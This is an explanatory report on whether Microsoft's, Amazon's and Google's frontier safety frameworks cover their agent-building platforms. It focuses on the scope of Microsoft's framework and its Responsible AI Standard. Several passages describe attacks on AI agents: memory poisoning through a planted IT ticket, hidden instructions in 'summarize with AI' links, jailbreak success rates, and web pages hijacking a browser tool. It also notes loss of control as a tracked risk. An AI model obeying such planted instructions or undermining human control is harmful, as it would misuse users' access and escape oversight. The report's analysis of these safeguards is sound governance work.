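# Do Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's Frontier Safety Frameworks Cover Their Agent-Building Platforms?

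## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what are cloud agent-building platforms?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for testing the company's most capable AI models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need before release. The three companies, often called hyperscalers, also dominate cloud computing, and each sells access to a platform on which customers build agents. An agent is software in which an AI model plans steps and acts through tools, for instance by querying a database or sending email. Many of the models on these platforms come from other developers. The cloud company may therefore not have made the model a customer's agent runs on, written the agent's instructions, or examined the computer systems it accesses.

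### How a framework works

A company writing a framework first names the severe risks, typically that a model could help with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires further review or safeguards. Staff or outside experts then test the model against the threshold. For the weapons risk, they might compare how far novices get on a relevant task with and without the model. A model that stays below every threshold goes through the usual release process. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards, and it must withhold the model if those safeguards don't reduce the risk enough.

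*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety, traces the earliest such policies to September 2023. It sorts their safeguards into two groups. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Deployment measures keep users from drawing on the model's dangerous abilities, either by changing how it responds or by limiting who gets access. Both groups protect a model, so a framework built on this pattern has no obvious place for an agent platform that runs hundreds of different models.

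### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), signatories without a published safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google had published the first version of its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Microsoft and Amazon followed, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies.

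The pledge covers systems as well as models, and deployment as well as development, so it is broader than the phrase "model testing" suggests. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the companies undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". Both pairs of words recur throughout the text. The companies promise to assess the risks of "frontier models or systems" before deploying them and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

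Two features of the text, however, suggest narrower coverage. First, the word "their" ties the duty to a company's own models and systems, but the text does not settle whether a model that Amazon hosts for another developer counts as Amazon's. Second, every commitment applies only to frontier AI, defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. The text defines neither "system" nor "deploy". On a broad reading, an agent service running a frontier model is a general-purpose system that the cloud company deploys. On a strict reading, "system" means finished products such as a company's own chatbot. An agent that a customer has built for one narrow job is hard to fit under either reading, because it is not general-purpose and does not belong to the cloud company.

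The passage on assessing risk gives a stronger basis for covering agent platforms. The signatories agreed that assessments should consider the context in which a model is deployed and its "foreseeable use and misuse", and that companies may define thresholds partly by deployment context. When Google places a new Gemini model on its own agent platform, it can foresee that customers will give the model tools and credentials. The Seoul text therefore gives Google good reason to test the model for that use, but does not clearly oblige it to test the platform itself, or the platform with other developers' models.

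The pledge is also voluntary, and signatories can change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. The UK government's press release, issued the same day, described the coming frameworks as addressing the risks of the companies' "frontier AI models", without mentioning systems in that description. What each framework covers therefore depends on the company's own text.

### Model, platform service, application

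An agent on one of these platforms has three layers. The bottom layer is the model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own, a model can write a request to run a script but cannot run it.

The platform service sits above the model. It sends the model the agent's instructions, a list of available tools and the record of the task so far. When the model requests a tool, the service runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the task ends. Engineers call the cycle the agent loop and the software that drives it a harness. The harness is part of the agent's scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model work as an agent.

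The top layer is the application, which combines one organisation's instructions, data, tools and permissions for a particular job. Microsoft's documentation for its agent service describes an agent as a model, instructions and tools. That is accurate but leaves out who supplies each part, which varies by platform.

### The four platforms and their current names

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's graphical tool for building agents, designed for people who may not program. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* explains that the customer describes the agent in plain language, specifies its instructions, knowledge sources, tools and triggers (events that start it), tests it, and publishes it to a website, Microsoft Teams or elsewhere. Agents can also have their own accounts and memory, so they can run recurring business processes. Moore (2026) introduced these features in October in *Delegate shared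 business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. Microsoft calls any agent a customer builds "your own product or service" and holds the customer solely responsible for its design, development and implementation.

Copilot Studio customers can choose models from several developers and combine agents that run on different models. In its March 2026 documentation, Microsoft labeled models from Anthropic and xAI "external". It did not apply the label to OpenAI's models, long the standard choice in Copilot Studio, although OpenAI is also a separate company. A third-party model can therefore look like one of Microsoft's own to someone using the product.

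Foundry Agent Service is Microsoft's platform for developers and part of Microsoft Foundry, whose catalogue offers more than 11,000 models by Microsoft's count. A customer can configure a "prompt agent" without writing code, by choosing a model and adding instructions and tools, or can write the control code for a "hosted agent" that Microsoft runs. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Hollan, 2026) describes a new managed harness, in public preview. Microsoft operates the agent loop and the sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the customer supplies knowledge, reusable skills and tools. Customers can replace the model without changing the agent's code.

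Amazon's original agent-building product, Bedrock Agents, launched in November 2023 on Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic in its notice *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing agents still work, but since 30 July 2026 AWS has accepted no new customers for the product and added no new models. Its successor is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore lists thirteen separate services, including a harness, memory, identity management, a web browser for agents and a policy service that intercepts tool calls before they run. With the harness, the customer specifies a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions) and a set of tools, and AWS runs each session on its own small virtual machine with access to files and a command line. Customers who want to control the agent's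 loop can deploy their own code instead.

AgentCore works with models both on and outside Bedrock, and a customer can switch between model providers during a session. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes a service that Amazon and OpenAI developed jointly, in which OpenAI's models and Codex harness run on AgentCore. In this service, OpenAI supplies part of the platform layer as well as the models.

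Google has renamed most of its tools. On 22 April 2026 it folded Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI development, into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Vertex AI Agent Engine, which hosts customers' agents, became Agent Runtime, and Vertex AI Studio became Agent Studio. Vertex AI Agent Builder became part of the new platform, and Model Garden, the model catalogue, lost only its "Vertex AI" prefix. The name "Vertex AI" is still common in older documents and in conversation, and here it means the same platform. Customers write agents in Google's Agent Development Kit or another framework and deploy them to Agent Runtime, or configure them through a managed service that Google Cloud put into preview in May. By November, according to Google Cloud's later notes, the catalogue included Gemini 4 models, Anthropic's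 Claude Fable 5.2, Meta's Muse models and DeepSeek's models.

Agents managed through some of these platforms can run outside the provider's own cloud. Google Cloud has a limited preview of a gateway that applies Google's access and safety policies to agents running on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reports that customers can now register outside agents with Foundry, and that a limited preview lets them run Foundry's hosted agents on their own clusters. The platform's provider may therefore supply an agent's model, computing environment and monitoring, or only its monitoring.

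### One agent, two models

Suppose a firm builds an IT support agent. An employee files a ticket because her laptop will not connect to the company network. The ticket triggers the agent, and the platform sends the ticket's text to the model along with the firm's instructions and a list of tools. The model requests a diagnostic script. The platform checks that the agent has permission to run it, runs it on the laptop and returns the output. The model then requests a second script to reset the network settings and drafts an email telling the employee to restart the laptop. The platform sends the email from the agent's account.

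The firm starts with a first-party model, meaning one made by the platform's host. This could be Gemini on Google's platform, Nova on Amazon's, or one of Microsoft's MAI models on Foundry. Six months later the firm switches to a third-party model such as Claude but keeps the same scripts, permissions and mailbox.

| Part of the agent | Supplier with the host's own model | Supplier with a third-party model |
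|---|---|---|
| The model, with its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests | Cloud company | Another developer |
| Agent loop, sandbox, memory, identity, logs | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Content filters and checks on tool calls | Cloud company builds them; customer configures them | Cloud company builds them; customer configures them |
| Instructions, tickets, scripts, mailbox, permissions | Customer | Customer |
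| Decision to put the agent to work | Customer | Customer |

The table assumes that the firm uses a managed harness. If the firm writes its own control code, the agent loop moves to the customer's side. If it uses OpenAI's harness on Amazon's cloud, part of the loop moves to the model maker's side. In the case the table shows, the switch changes only the top row, but that row matters a great deal for a policy about models. Before the switch, the company that tested the model also ran the platform and could test the two together. Afterwards, the developer, who knows the model best, doesn't help choose the scripts, and the cloud company that runs them may never have tested the model for severe risks.

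### Three meanings of "cover"

A company that says its framework "covers" an agent platform could mean at least three things, and the claim could be true in one sense but false in the others.

Platform coverage means that the cloud company has assessed the service itself for severe risks. Its testers would examine what the harness, sandbox, long-term memory and ready-made tools add to a model's dangerous abilities, and whether the platform's controls stop customers or intruders from misusing it. The results would apply to some degree to every agent on the service, including the IT support agent.

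Model coverage means that someone has assessed the model inside the agent. The cloud company or an outside developer may have done the assessment, with or without giving the model tools like those on the platform. The result applies to every agent that uses the model, even if the testers knew nothing about the firm or its scripts.

Agent coverage, the most demanding kind, means that somebody has assessed the finished agent with its actual instructions, data and permissions. For the IT support agent, that would include checking what happens when a ticket contains hostile instructions and the agent has administrator rights on two thousand laptops. The customer is in the best position to run this test because nobody else knows all the parts, but few customers have the expertise to judge severe risks.

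The firm's change of model affects each kind of coverage differently. Any assessment of the platform remains valid, provided the testers did not rely on the host's own model behaving well. The host's tests of its own model no longer apply, and the new developer's tests, if there are any, replace them. Any test of the finished agent needs to be repeated, because a different model may use the same scripts differently.

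## Does Microsoft's frontier framework reach Copilot Studio and Foundry Agent Service?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, covers Copilot Studio and Foundry Agent Service only through the models that run on them, and it applies to few of those models. It commits Microsoft to testing highly capable models that the company develops itself or retrains heavily. Its fifteen pages don't name either platform, and they mention agents only once, listing a "multi-agent setup" among the ways to draw out a model's full abilities. If a customer builds an agent on an OpenAI or Anthropic model that Microsoft hosts but has not retrained, no clause clearly obliges Microsoft to assess any part of that agent for severe risks.

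### Which models Microsoft has to screen

Microsoft commits to running its "most advanced models" through a leading indicator assessment, an initial screening on general benchmarks that determines whether a model gets deeper risk testing. It doesn't define "most advanced", but it requires the assessment in two cases. The first is when a model is "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", such as the EU's AI Act and recent statutes in California and New York. The second is when Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes" a model, whether its own or another company's, which means training it further with more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

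The legal trigger probably doesn't extend to other companies' models, although its wording, "any model" within the scope of those laws, could be read to include them. The clause appears in a passage about Microsoft's own most advanced models. And if Microsoft already screened every frontier model it hosted, it would have little need for a separate rule about third-party frontier models that it fine-tunes.

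In the appendix, Microsoft twice describes the framework as one that "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". This is Microsoft's plainest description of what the framework covers, and it leaves out both platforms and hosted third-party models. However, the phrase appears only in passing, in entries on risks for which Microsoft has not yet set thresholds, so it carries less weight than a clause defining the framework's scope would.

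### What the 2026 revision changed

The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), drew the boundary mainly by capability.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models Microsoft must screen | Models it optimises for frontier capabilities or expects may have them; any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models within the scope of frontier AI laws; models it substantially fine-tunes |
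| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat of the screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |
| Discussion of how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

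In the change log, Microsoft links the revision to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to the California and New York acts. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the compute threshold for Microsoft's own models sold in Europe is now ten times lower than before. But Microsoft also removed the clause about any model it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities". Under that clause, the company's own judgement could bring a model under the framework even if no law covered it. The clause also gave some support to the idea that Microsoft should screen the best models it hosts for others, because the company could hardly deny expecting frontier capabilities from them.

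A smaller deletion affects the next step, in which a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" still goes on to deeper testing. In 2025 a footnote defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one advanced general-purpose ability, or better than frontier performance across most such abilities. Microsoft has since removed the footnote, and the current version doesn't define the term.

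Neither version treats a change to a platform as a trigger. Microsoft has promised to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, and the February 2026 text is still current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, describes only one framework change in its review of the year, the addition of loss-of-control risks in the February revision.

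### The one-third rule in numbers

Suppose another developer trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. If Microsoft knows that figure, it has to screen its own fine-tuned version once the extra training exceeds about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer keeps the figure secret, Microsoft applies a default threshold of one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is ten times stricter for this model.

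The IT support agent from the previous section uses zero fine-tuning compute, because the firm's instructions, tools and permissions leave the model's weights unchanged. Running the agent every day does use compute, but the rule counts only the compute used for training.

The firm might also fine-tune the model on 10,000 old tickets. If each ticket has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the training passes over the set three times, the model trains on 30 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. With 35 billion parameters in use, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 1/500,000 of the lower threshold. Even a larger run would not count, because the rule concerns fine-tuning by Microsoft, and here the customer is doing it.

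The fine-tuning rule is a sensible way to identify when Microsoft has turned another developer's model into a substantially new one. But agents become more capable through tools, access and a better harness, which require no training, so the rule is poor at detecting these gains. Microsoft acknowledged a version of this problem in 2025, when it said it would revisit its pre-training trigger as developers found other ways to improve models, including by using more computation when the model runs. The fine-tuning rule it added a year later is also based on training compute.

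### From screening to an executive decision

Microsoft screens each in-scope model during and after pre-training, after post-training, and before deployment. The benchmarks measure six general abilities, including advanced software engineering and "autonomy, planning, and tool use". A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to detect a jump in ability.

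A model that shows frontier capabilities then undergoes a deeper assessment for the five tracked capabilities:

- **Weapons:** significant help to someone developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.
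- **Loss of control:** undermining human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

Testers try to elicit the model's full ability and consider how much it adds to existing tools and open-weight models. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability. On weapons, a model is rated high if it gives someone with, for example, a general science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known weapon. On autonomy, a medium model can handle software tasks that would take a person a few hours. A model is rated high if it can do general work that would take a person several days, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.

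Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical gets further review and added safeguards until a new evaluation puts it at medium or below. If Microsoft cannot lower the rating to that level, it promises to pause development and deployment. Staff send the ratings and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The ratings and recommendation cover only the model, and the framework sets up no equivalent decision for a new harness in Foundry or a new kind of tool in Copilot Studio.

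The rating scale also has no published level at which loss of control, a risk Microsoft tracks, would stop a release. Microsoft has set thresholds for weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy but is still "researching approaches" to evaluating loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its September transparency report warns that agentic capabilities can increase the risk of losing effective control.

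### The clauses that come closest to agents

Under the framework, Microsoft repeats the screening every six months to pick up "post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling". If Microsoft reran the benchmarks on one of its own models inside Foundry's new managed harness, it would learn how much the harness adds to the model's capabilities. But the framework lets testers choose the tooling, and the repeat screening applies only to models already in scope.

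In the deeper assessment, testers should consider "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" on the dangerous task, and should allow for the resources that real attackers would have. This can be a harsher test than an ordinary commercial agent would provide, because the testers are looking for the strongest set-up. From a good result, the firm with the IT support agent could learn a fair amount about whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack, but very little about what a hostile ticket could make the agent do. The testers don't use the firm's scripts, and no model evaluation measures the access an attacker would get by hijacking the agent.

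Microsoft lists "the ability to fine-tune the model" among the material changes that call for repeating the deeper assessment. Letting Foundry customers fine-tune an MAI model that Microsoft had already rated therefore appears to require a new assessment. The list of examples ends in "etc.", which leaves Microsoft to decide whether a major new set of tools also qualifies.

Microsoft also commits to giving outside builders and its own teams information on performance and responsible use, along with "suggested system-level evaluations". These are useful to a customer with the staff to run them, but the framework does not require the customer to do so, or Microsoft to check. The commitment belongs to the company's wider governance programme, which the framework describes before its own rules.

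### How Microsoft tested its own models

MAI-Thinking-1 shows how little outsiders can learn about the framework's use in practice. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, released this reasoning model in June 2026, at first to selected Foundry customers. Its public preview on Foundry began on 12 August (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, 2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not mention the framework or give a risk rating. For safety information, it refers readers to the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope for this release".

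The report describes safety tests in which internal red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, ran more than 2,170 scenarios over fifteen rounds. Microsoft AI also measured whether the model refused requests about weapons, and how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) succeeded. The most adaptive attacks worked about 27% of the time, a rate similar to that against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The framework's thresholds concern how far forbidden content would take someone towards a working weapon, but these tests measure only how easily someone can extract that content. The internal red teamers also excluded agentic tool use, although Microsoft had trained the model for agentic coding.

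Microsoft may still have followed its own rules. The model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, and Microsoft trained its base on 33.55 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold. That estimate omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward, so the true total is higher and could be closer to 10²⁵. The EU threshold is relevant because Microsoft placed the model on the EU market on 12 August, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). If the total stayed under that threshold, the legal trigger probably did not apply. The fine-tuning rule could not apply, because Microsoft trained the model from scratch.

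That leaves the loose phrase "most advanced models", which MAI-Thinking-1 arguably fitted in June. Microsoft may have run the screening, found no frontier capabilities and stopped there, as the framework allows. The technical report gives many benchmark scores of the right general kind, such as 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. (Its 97% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems would not help, because a test with scores that high fails the 70% rule.) But Microsoft has not presented the report's scores as a leading indicator assessment.

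The warning most relevant to someone building an agent is in the Foundry catalogue. In the August entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft cautions that it has not evaluated the model for "fully autonomous agentic deployments that act on untrusted external content" without human oversight or controls in the harness. It also makes integrators responsible for the security boundary around any tools. The IT support agent is close to the case Microsoft warns about, since anyone who can file a ticket can write text that the agent will read. Foundry supplies some harness controls, but the firm has to judge whether they are good enough.

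Microsoft tested a more specialised model much harder. Its July model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), covers a small model fine-tuned for MDASH, Microsoft's multi-model system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's AI Red Team ran benchmarks that "can serve as leading indicators of cyber capability", including malware generation and end-to-end exploit development. It then tried to elicit autonomy and tool use, and placed the model in realistic security work to see whether several outputs could add up to something more serious. An outside assessor found no critical-severity problems. The card's vocabulary is close to the framework's, but the card does not cite the framework or give a low-to-critical rating.

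Microsoft also ran the model inside MDASH. When it replaced 80% of the system's existing models with this one, the score on CyberGym, a set of vulnerability analysis tasks, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. According to the card, the model may also score higher on the other benchmarks within MDASH than it did alone. Microsoft was testing the model together with the agent system around it, as platform coverage would require. It could do this because MDASH is its own application, open only to approved customers, with every component known in advance, whereas Copilot Studio customers choose the components themselves.

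Cyber models also show a weakness in tying the framework's scope to laws that rely heavily on training compute. *Microsoft AI's Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance (2026)* reports that the successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. A cheap, specialized model like this could have frontier ability in a tracked area and still fall below a legal compute threshold. Whether the framework applied would then depend on how Microsoft interpreted "most advanced".

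Microsoft's larger model, MAI-Base-2, should give a clearer test. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) covers Microsoft's October announcement that it had finished pre-training the model, which uses 80 billion parameters per token. If Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as its predecessor, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but well below the 2025 framework's trigger of 10²⁶, so the revised framework would have covered a model that the old one missed. If a Foundry agent used a finished version of MAI-Base-2, the framework would then cover the agent's underlying model, provided Microsoft offered that model in Europe.

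### The case for a broader reading

There is a reasonable argument that this reading takes the framework too much in isolation. Microsoft describes the framework as "integrated with" a governance programme that "applies to all AI models and systems developed and deployed by Microsoft". Foundry Agent Service and Copilot Studio are AI systems in the ordinary sense, and Microsoft deploys them. A paragraph added in 2026 also refers to "this framework and the products to which it applies". The framework also originated in the Seoul commitments, which cover systems as well as models.

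Microsoft's wording weighs against applying the framework's tests to everything in its wider programme. In the sentence about integration, the phrase about applying to all models and systems describes the wider programme, not the framework. Microsoft then says that the framework focuses on its most capable models to avoid "imposing requirements on less capable models", which the wider programme governs. That distinction would disappear if integration were enough to extend the framework's tests to everything in the programme. The paragraph about products introduces a list of certifications for security and AI management, and adds no severe-risk test for any product.

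Microsoft made the same distinction in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), prepared for the OECD. The report places the framework under the development and deployment of "highly capable AI models". For "advanced AI systems", it lists other tools, including restrictions on certain uses and extra review of sensitive ones. Microsoft describes all of this as a layered approach, which supports the claim that it governs its platforms in some way, but the framework sits in the layer for models.

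The choice between the readings matters most when a platform changes but the model does not. Suppose Microsoft adds a tool to Foundry's managed harness that makes agents much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a customer uses it with Claude. Because Microsoft neither developed nor fine-tuned Claude, the framework requires no screening, rating or executive decision, however dangerous the combination. Microsoft wrote in September that governance based on evaluating individual models is "less effective at addressing system-level interactions". Any duty to examine the new tool before release would have to come from the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for all its AI products.

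## What does Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard require of its agent platforms?

Unlike the Frontier Governance Framework, the Responsible AI Standard covers Foundry Agent Service and Copilot Studio as products in their own right. Before Microsoft releases a platform or a major new feature for one, its staff must identify, measure and reduce the risks and show reviewers the results. The Standard does not require Microsoft to assess the agents that customers build themselves. Microsoft hasn't made clear whether it requires severe-risk testing when a platform runs another company's frontier model.

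### The new Standard and how much of it is public

Microsoft adopted the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and revised it in 2022. According to AGORA's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the 2022 version required impact assessments, continuing evaluation, human oversight and clear documentation of a system's capabilities and limits. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and, over the next two years, separate guidance on persistent memory, agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, and more autonomous agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company has since rebuilt the whole Standard.

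Outsiders appear to know the new version only through such descriptions. The independent guide *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2* still listed the 2022 text as the public version in May 2026, and Microsoft did not reprint the new text in its September transparency report. So outsiders can see how Microsoft has organised its requirements for agent platforms, but not how it has worded them or what test result would block a release.

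Outside auditors have certified both Foundry and Copilot Studio under ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The auditors examine how a company manages AI, so the certificates support Microsoft's claim to follow a process but don't show how either platform performed in a test.

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter applies to AI technology that Microsoft makes and sets separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. Microsoft gives Foundry Agent Service as its example of a platform service. Microsoft doesn't say which of these categories Copilot Studio belongs to, but the chapter still applies because Microsoft makes it. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, applies when Microsoft gives another company's AI application to its employees or offers it to outside users through Microsoft's own websites and products.

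The Developer Chapter's core requirements apply to everything in a layer. The first is to "know" the technology by identifying which of its capabilities and uses need further assessment. Its scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agentic AI and sensitive interactions. Microsoft has given the most detail about the rules for sensitive interactions, which require teams to prevent the AI from behaving as if it were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

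Foundry Agent Service should therefore have to meet the core requirements for platform services and the scenario requirements for agentic AI. Microsoft hasn't published a list of the agentic requirements, but it aligns the Standard with its security rules for software development, which now cover agent identity, access control, memory safeguards, logging and reliable ways to shut an agent down. Microsoft also says in its online summary of the changes that the Standard now includes policies that used to be separate.

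### How Microsoft assessed long-term memory for agents

Microsoft's published example of applying the process to a platform service is long-term memory in Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft released the feature in public preview in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Until then, most agents forgot each conversation when it ended. When memory is on, the service stores summaries of past chats, users' preferences and other context, and retrieves them in later sessions.

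Memory is a good test of a platform standard because it creates a risk whichever model the agent uses. In an attack known as memory poisoning, someone might file a ticket with the IT support agent claiming that the company has approved a certain script for every laptop. If the agent stores the claim as a fact, it may run the script weeks later while handling an employee's unrelated ticket. Microsoft's researchers have identified a commercial form of this attack, in which links behind "summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions for an assistant to favour certain products in future.

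The product team first maps the risks by listing what could go wrong. Microsoft's new threat-modelling method for agents covers memory poisoning, misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they should not have, and interference between agents. The team then measures the risks with baseline evaluations. The company's AI Red Team also attacks novel or high-impact technology. The red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025 and deepened its expertise in memory poisoning.

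The team adds controls to manage the risks. For example, in a later preview of memory, Microsoft added tools for inspecting, correcting and deleting individual memories, and for setting a default expiry time. Reviewers check the evidence before release, and Microsoft often releases features in stages. Memory was still in preview, under preview terms, in June 2026.

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states that the team mapped, measured and managed the risks of the service "to ensure its safe release". The published summary of this case doesn't specify which attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded or which models they used. The launch post reported evaluations on memory benchmarks, which measure how well an agent recalls information. An agent could score well on those and still accept a false memory from an attacker. The evidence that Microsoft assessed the feature is therefore much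 better than the evidence about how well it resisted attack.

Microsoft discloses more about Copilot Cowork, its agent for sending emails, managing calendars and doing other tasks in Microsoft 365. Reviewers and the AI Red Team identified its main risks as jailbreaks, hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads, harmful output and inaccuracy. The developers ran custom evaluations for these risks and made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks but gives no figures or baseline. Even so, this is close to full coverage of the agent. As with MDASH, that was possible because Microsoft had put the agent together itself.

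The Standard should also cover a dangerous new hacking tool added to Foundry's managed harness, even though the frontier framework doesn't. The harness is Microsoft's own technology, so the team responsible for it would have to map and measure the new risk. Microsoft's central evaluation teams focused particularly on offensive cyber risks over the past year. The framework sets risk ratings for models, but Microsoft has published none for platforms, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the tool would have to be before the Standard required Microsoft to withhold it.

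### Which releases get closer review

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases before launch, about 30% of which involved agents. An employee starts a review by answering a few factual questions, and the system uses the answers to assign requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step, where a wrong answer could give a risky product too light a review.

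Some releases also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the company's Office of Responsible AI advises on high-impact products. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets priority for healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

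The office handled more than 450 of these cases in the same twelve months, nearly a quarter of all those it has processed since 2019. More than 30%, or at least 135, involved agents, including autonomous features in workplace software and agents that operate computers. Microsoft doesn't report how many cases ended in a refusal, a delay or a redesign, so the figures can't be used to judge how strict the reviewers are.

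The Sensitive Use criteria are hard to apply to a platform with no fixed purpose. Microsoft's documentation calls Foundry Agent Service "use-case agnostic". A customer could use it to screen job applicants, which would affect the applicants' life opportunities. If that possibility were enough, every general-purpose platform would qualify as a Sensitive Use. Microsoft hasn't said that either of its agent platforms went through a Sensitive Use review as a whole.

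Reviewers seem to read the criteria broadly when a Microsoft application acts as an agent. Microsoft explains that Copilot Cowork qualified for Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities, which are not one of the three grounds. Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot also went through this review. The summary of the Foundry memory case mentions no such review, although the two features do much the same thing. That may only be because the summary is short, but it would also fit a process that works best when reviewers know who will use a product and for what.

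The Standard's requirements also depend on who builds the agent. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases were custom solutions that Microsoft developed for particular customers, and the Developer Chapter covers that work. If a firm hires Microsoft to build its IT support agent, Microsoft's staff must apply the Standard to the finished agent and refer it for Sensitive Use review if it meets the criteria. Nobody has those duties under the Standard if the firm's own staff build an identical agent in Copilot Studio.

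### What passes to the customer

Microsoft handles hosting, scaling, identity, monitoring and enterprise security for agents on Foundry Agent Service. The service's transparency note, a public guide to what the product can do and where it may fail, leaves most decisions about a particular agent to the customer. Since January 2026, Microsoft has also published 20 application and platform cards in a newer format, which explain how the company and its customers divide responsibility.

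| Matter | Microsoft's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| The agent service | Assess it, secure it, monitor it and respond to incidents | Configure it for the job |
| The model | Provide a catalogue and documentation | Evaluate the model's limitations before choosing it |
| Outside tools, servers and agents | Provide the connection | Check them and the data they receive |
| Browser automation | Supply the tool and warn of its risks | Accept responsibility and liability for its use |
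| The finished agent | Supply evaluation and tracing tools | Test it, limit its actions and arrange human oversight |
| Legal compliance | Comply as developer of the service | Establish which laws apply to the agent |

The row on outside tools is important because much of an agent's power comes from its connections. Microsoft states that it "did not create, test, or verify" third-party systems that a customer connects, and it accepts no responsibility for their use. It attaches a similar condition to its own browser automation tool. It warns that malicious web pages could make the tool carry out unintended commands and compromise any account it can reach. Customers who use the tool acknowledge that they bear the liability, including for agents they pass on to others. The Standard requires Microsoft to reduce such a risk before release, and the note then transfers much of the remaining risk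 to customers.

The note has some practical advice for the firm with the IT support agent. Microsoft urges care with agents that can "grant access to critical systems", and recommends restricting their permissions, defining which actions need approval and making sure a person can override them. Most of this is advice to "consider" something, and the note doesn't describe any check by Microsoft that the customer has followed it. The note covers injury, discrimination, privacy and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), but doesn't mention biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. For those risks, the customer has only the general instruction to evaluate the model.

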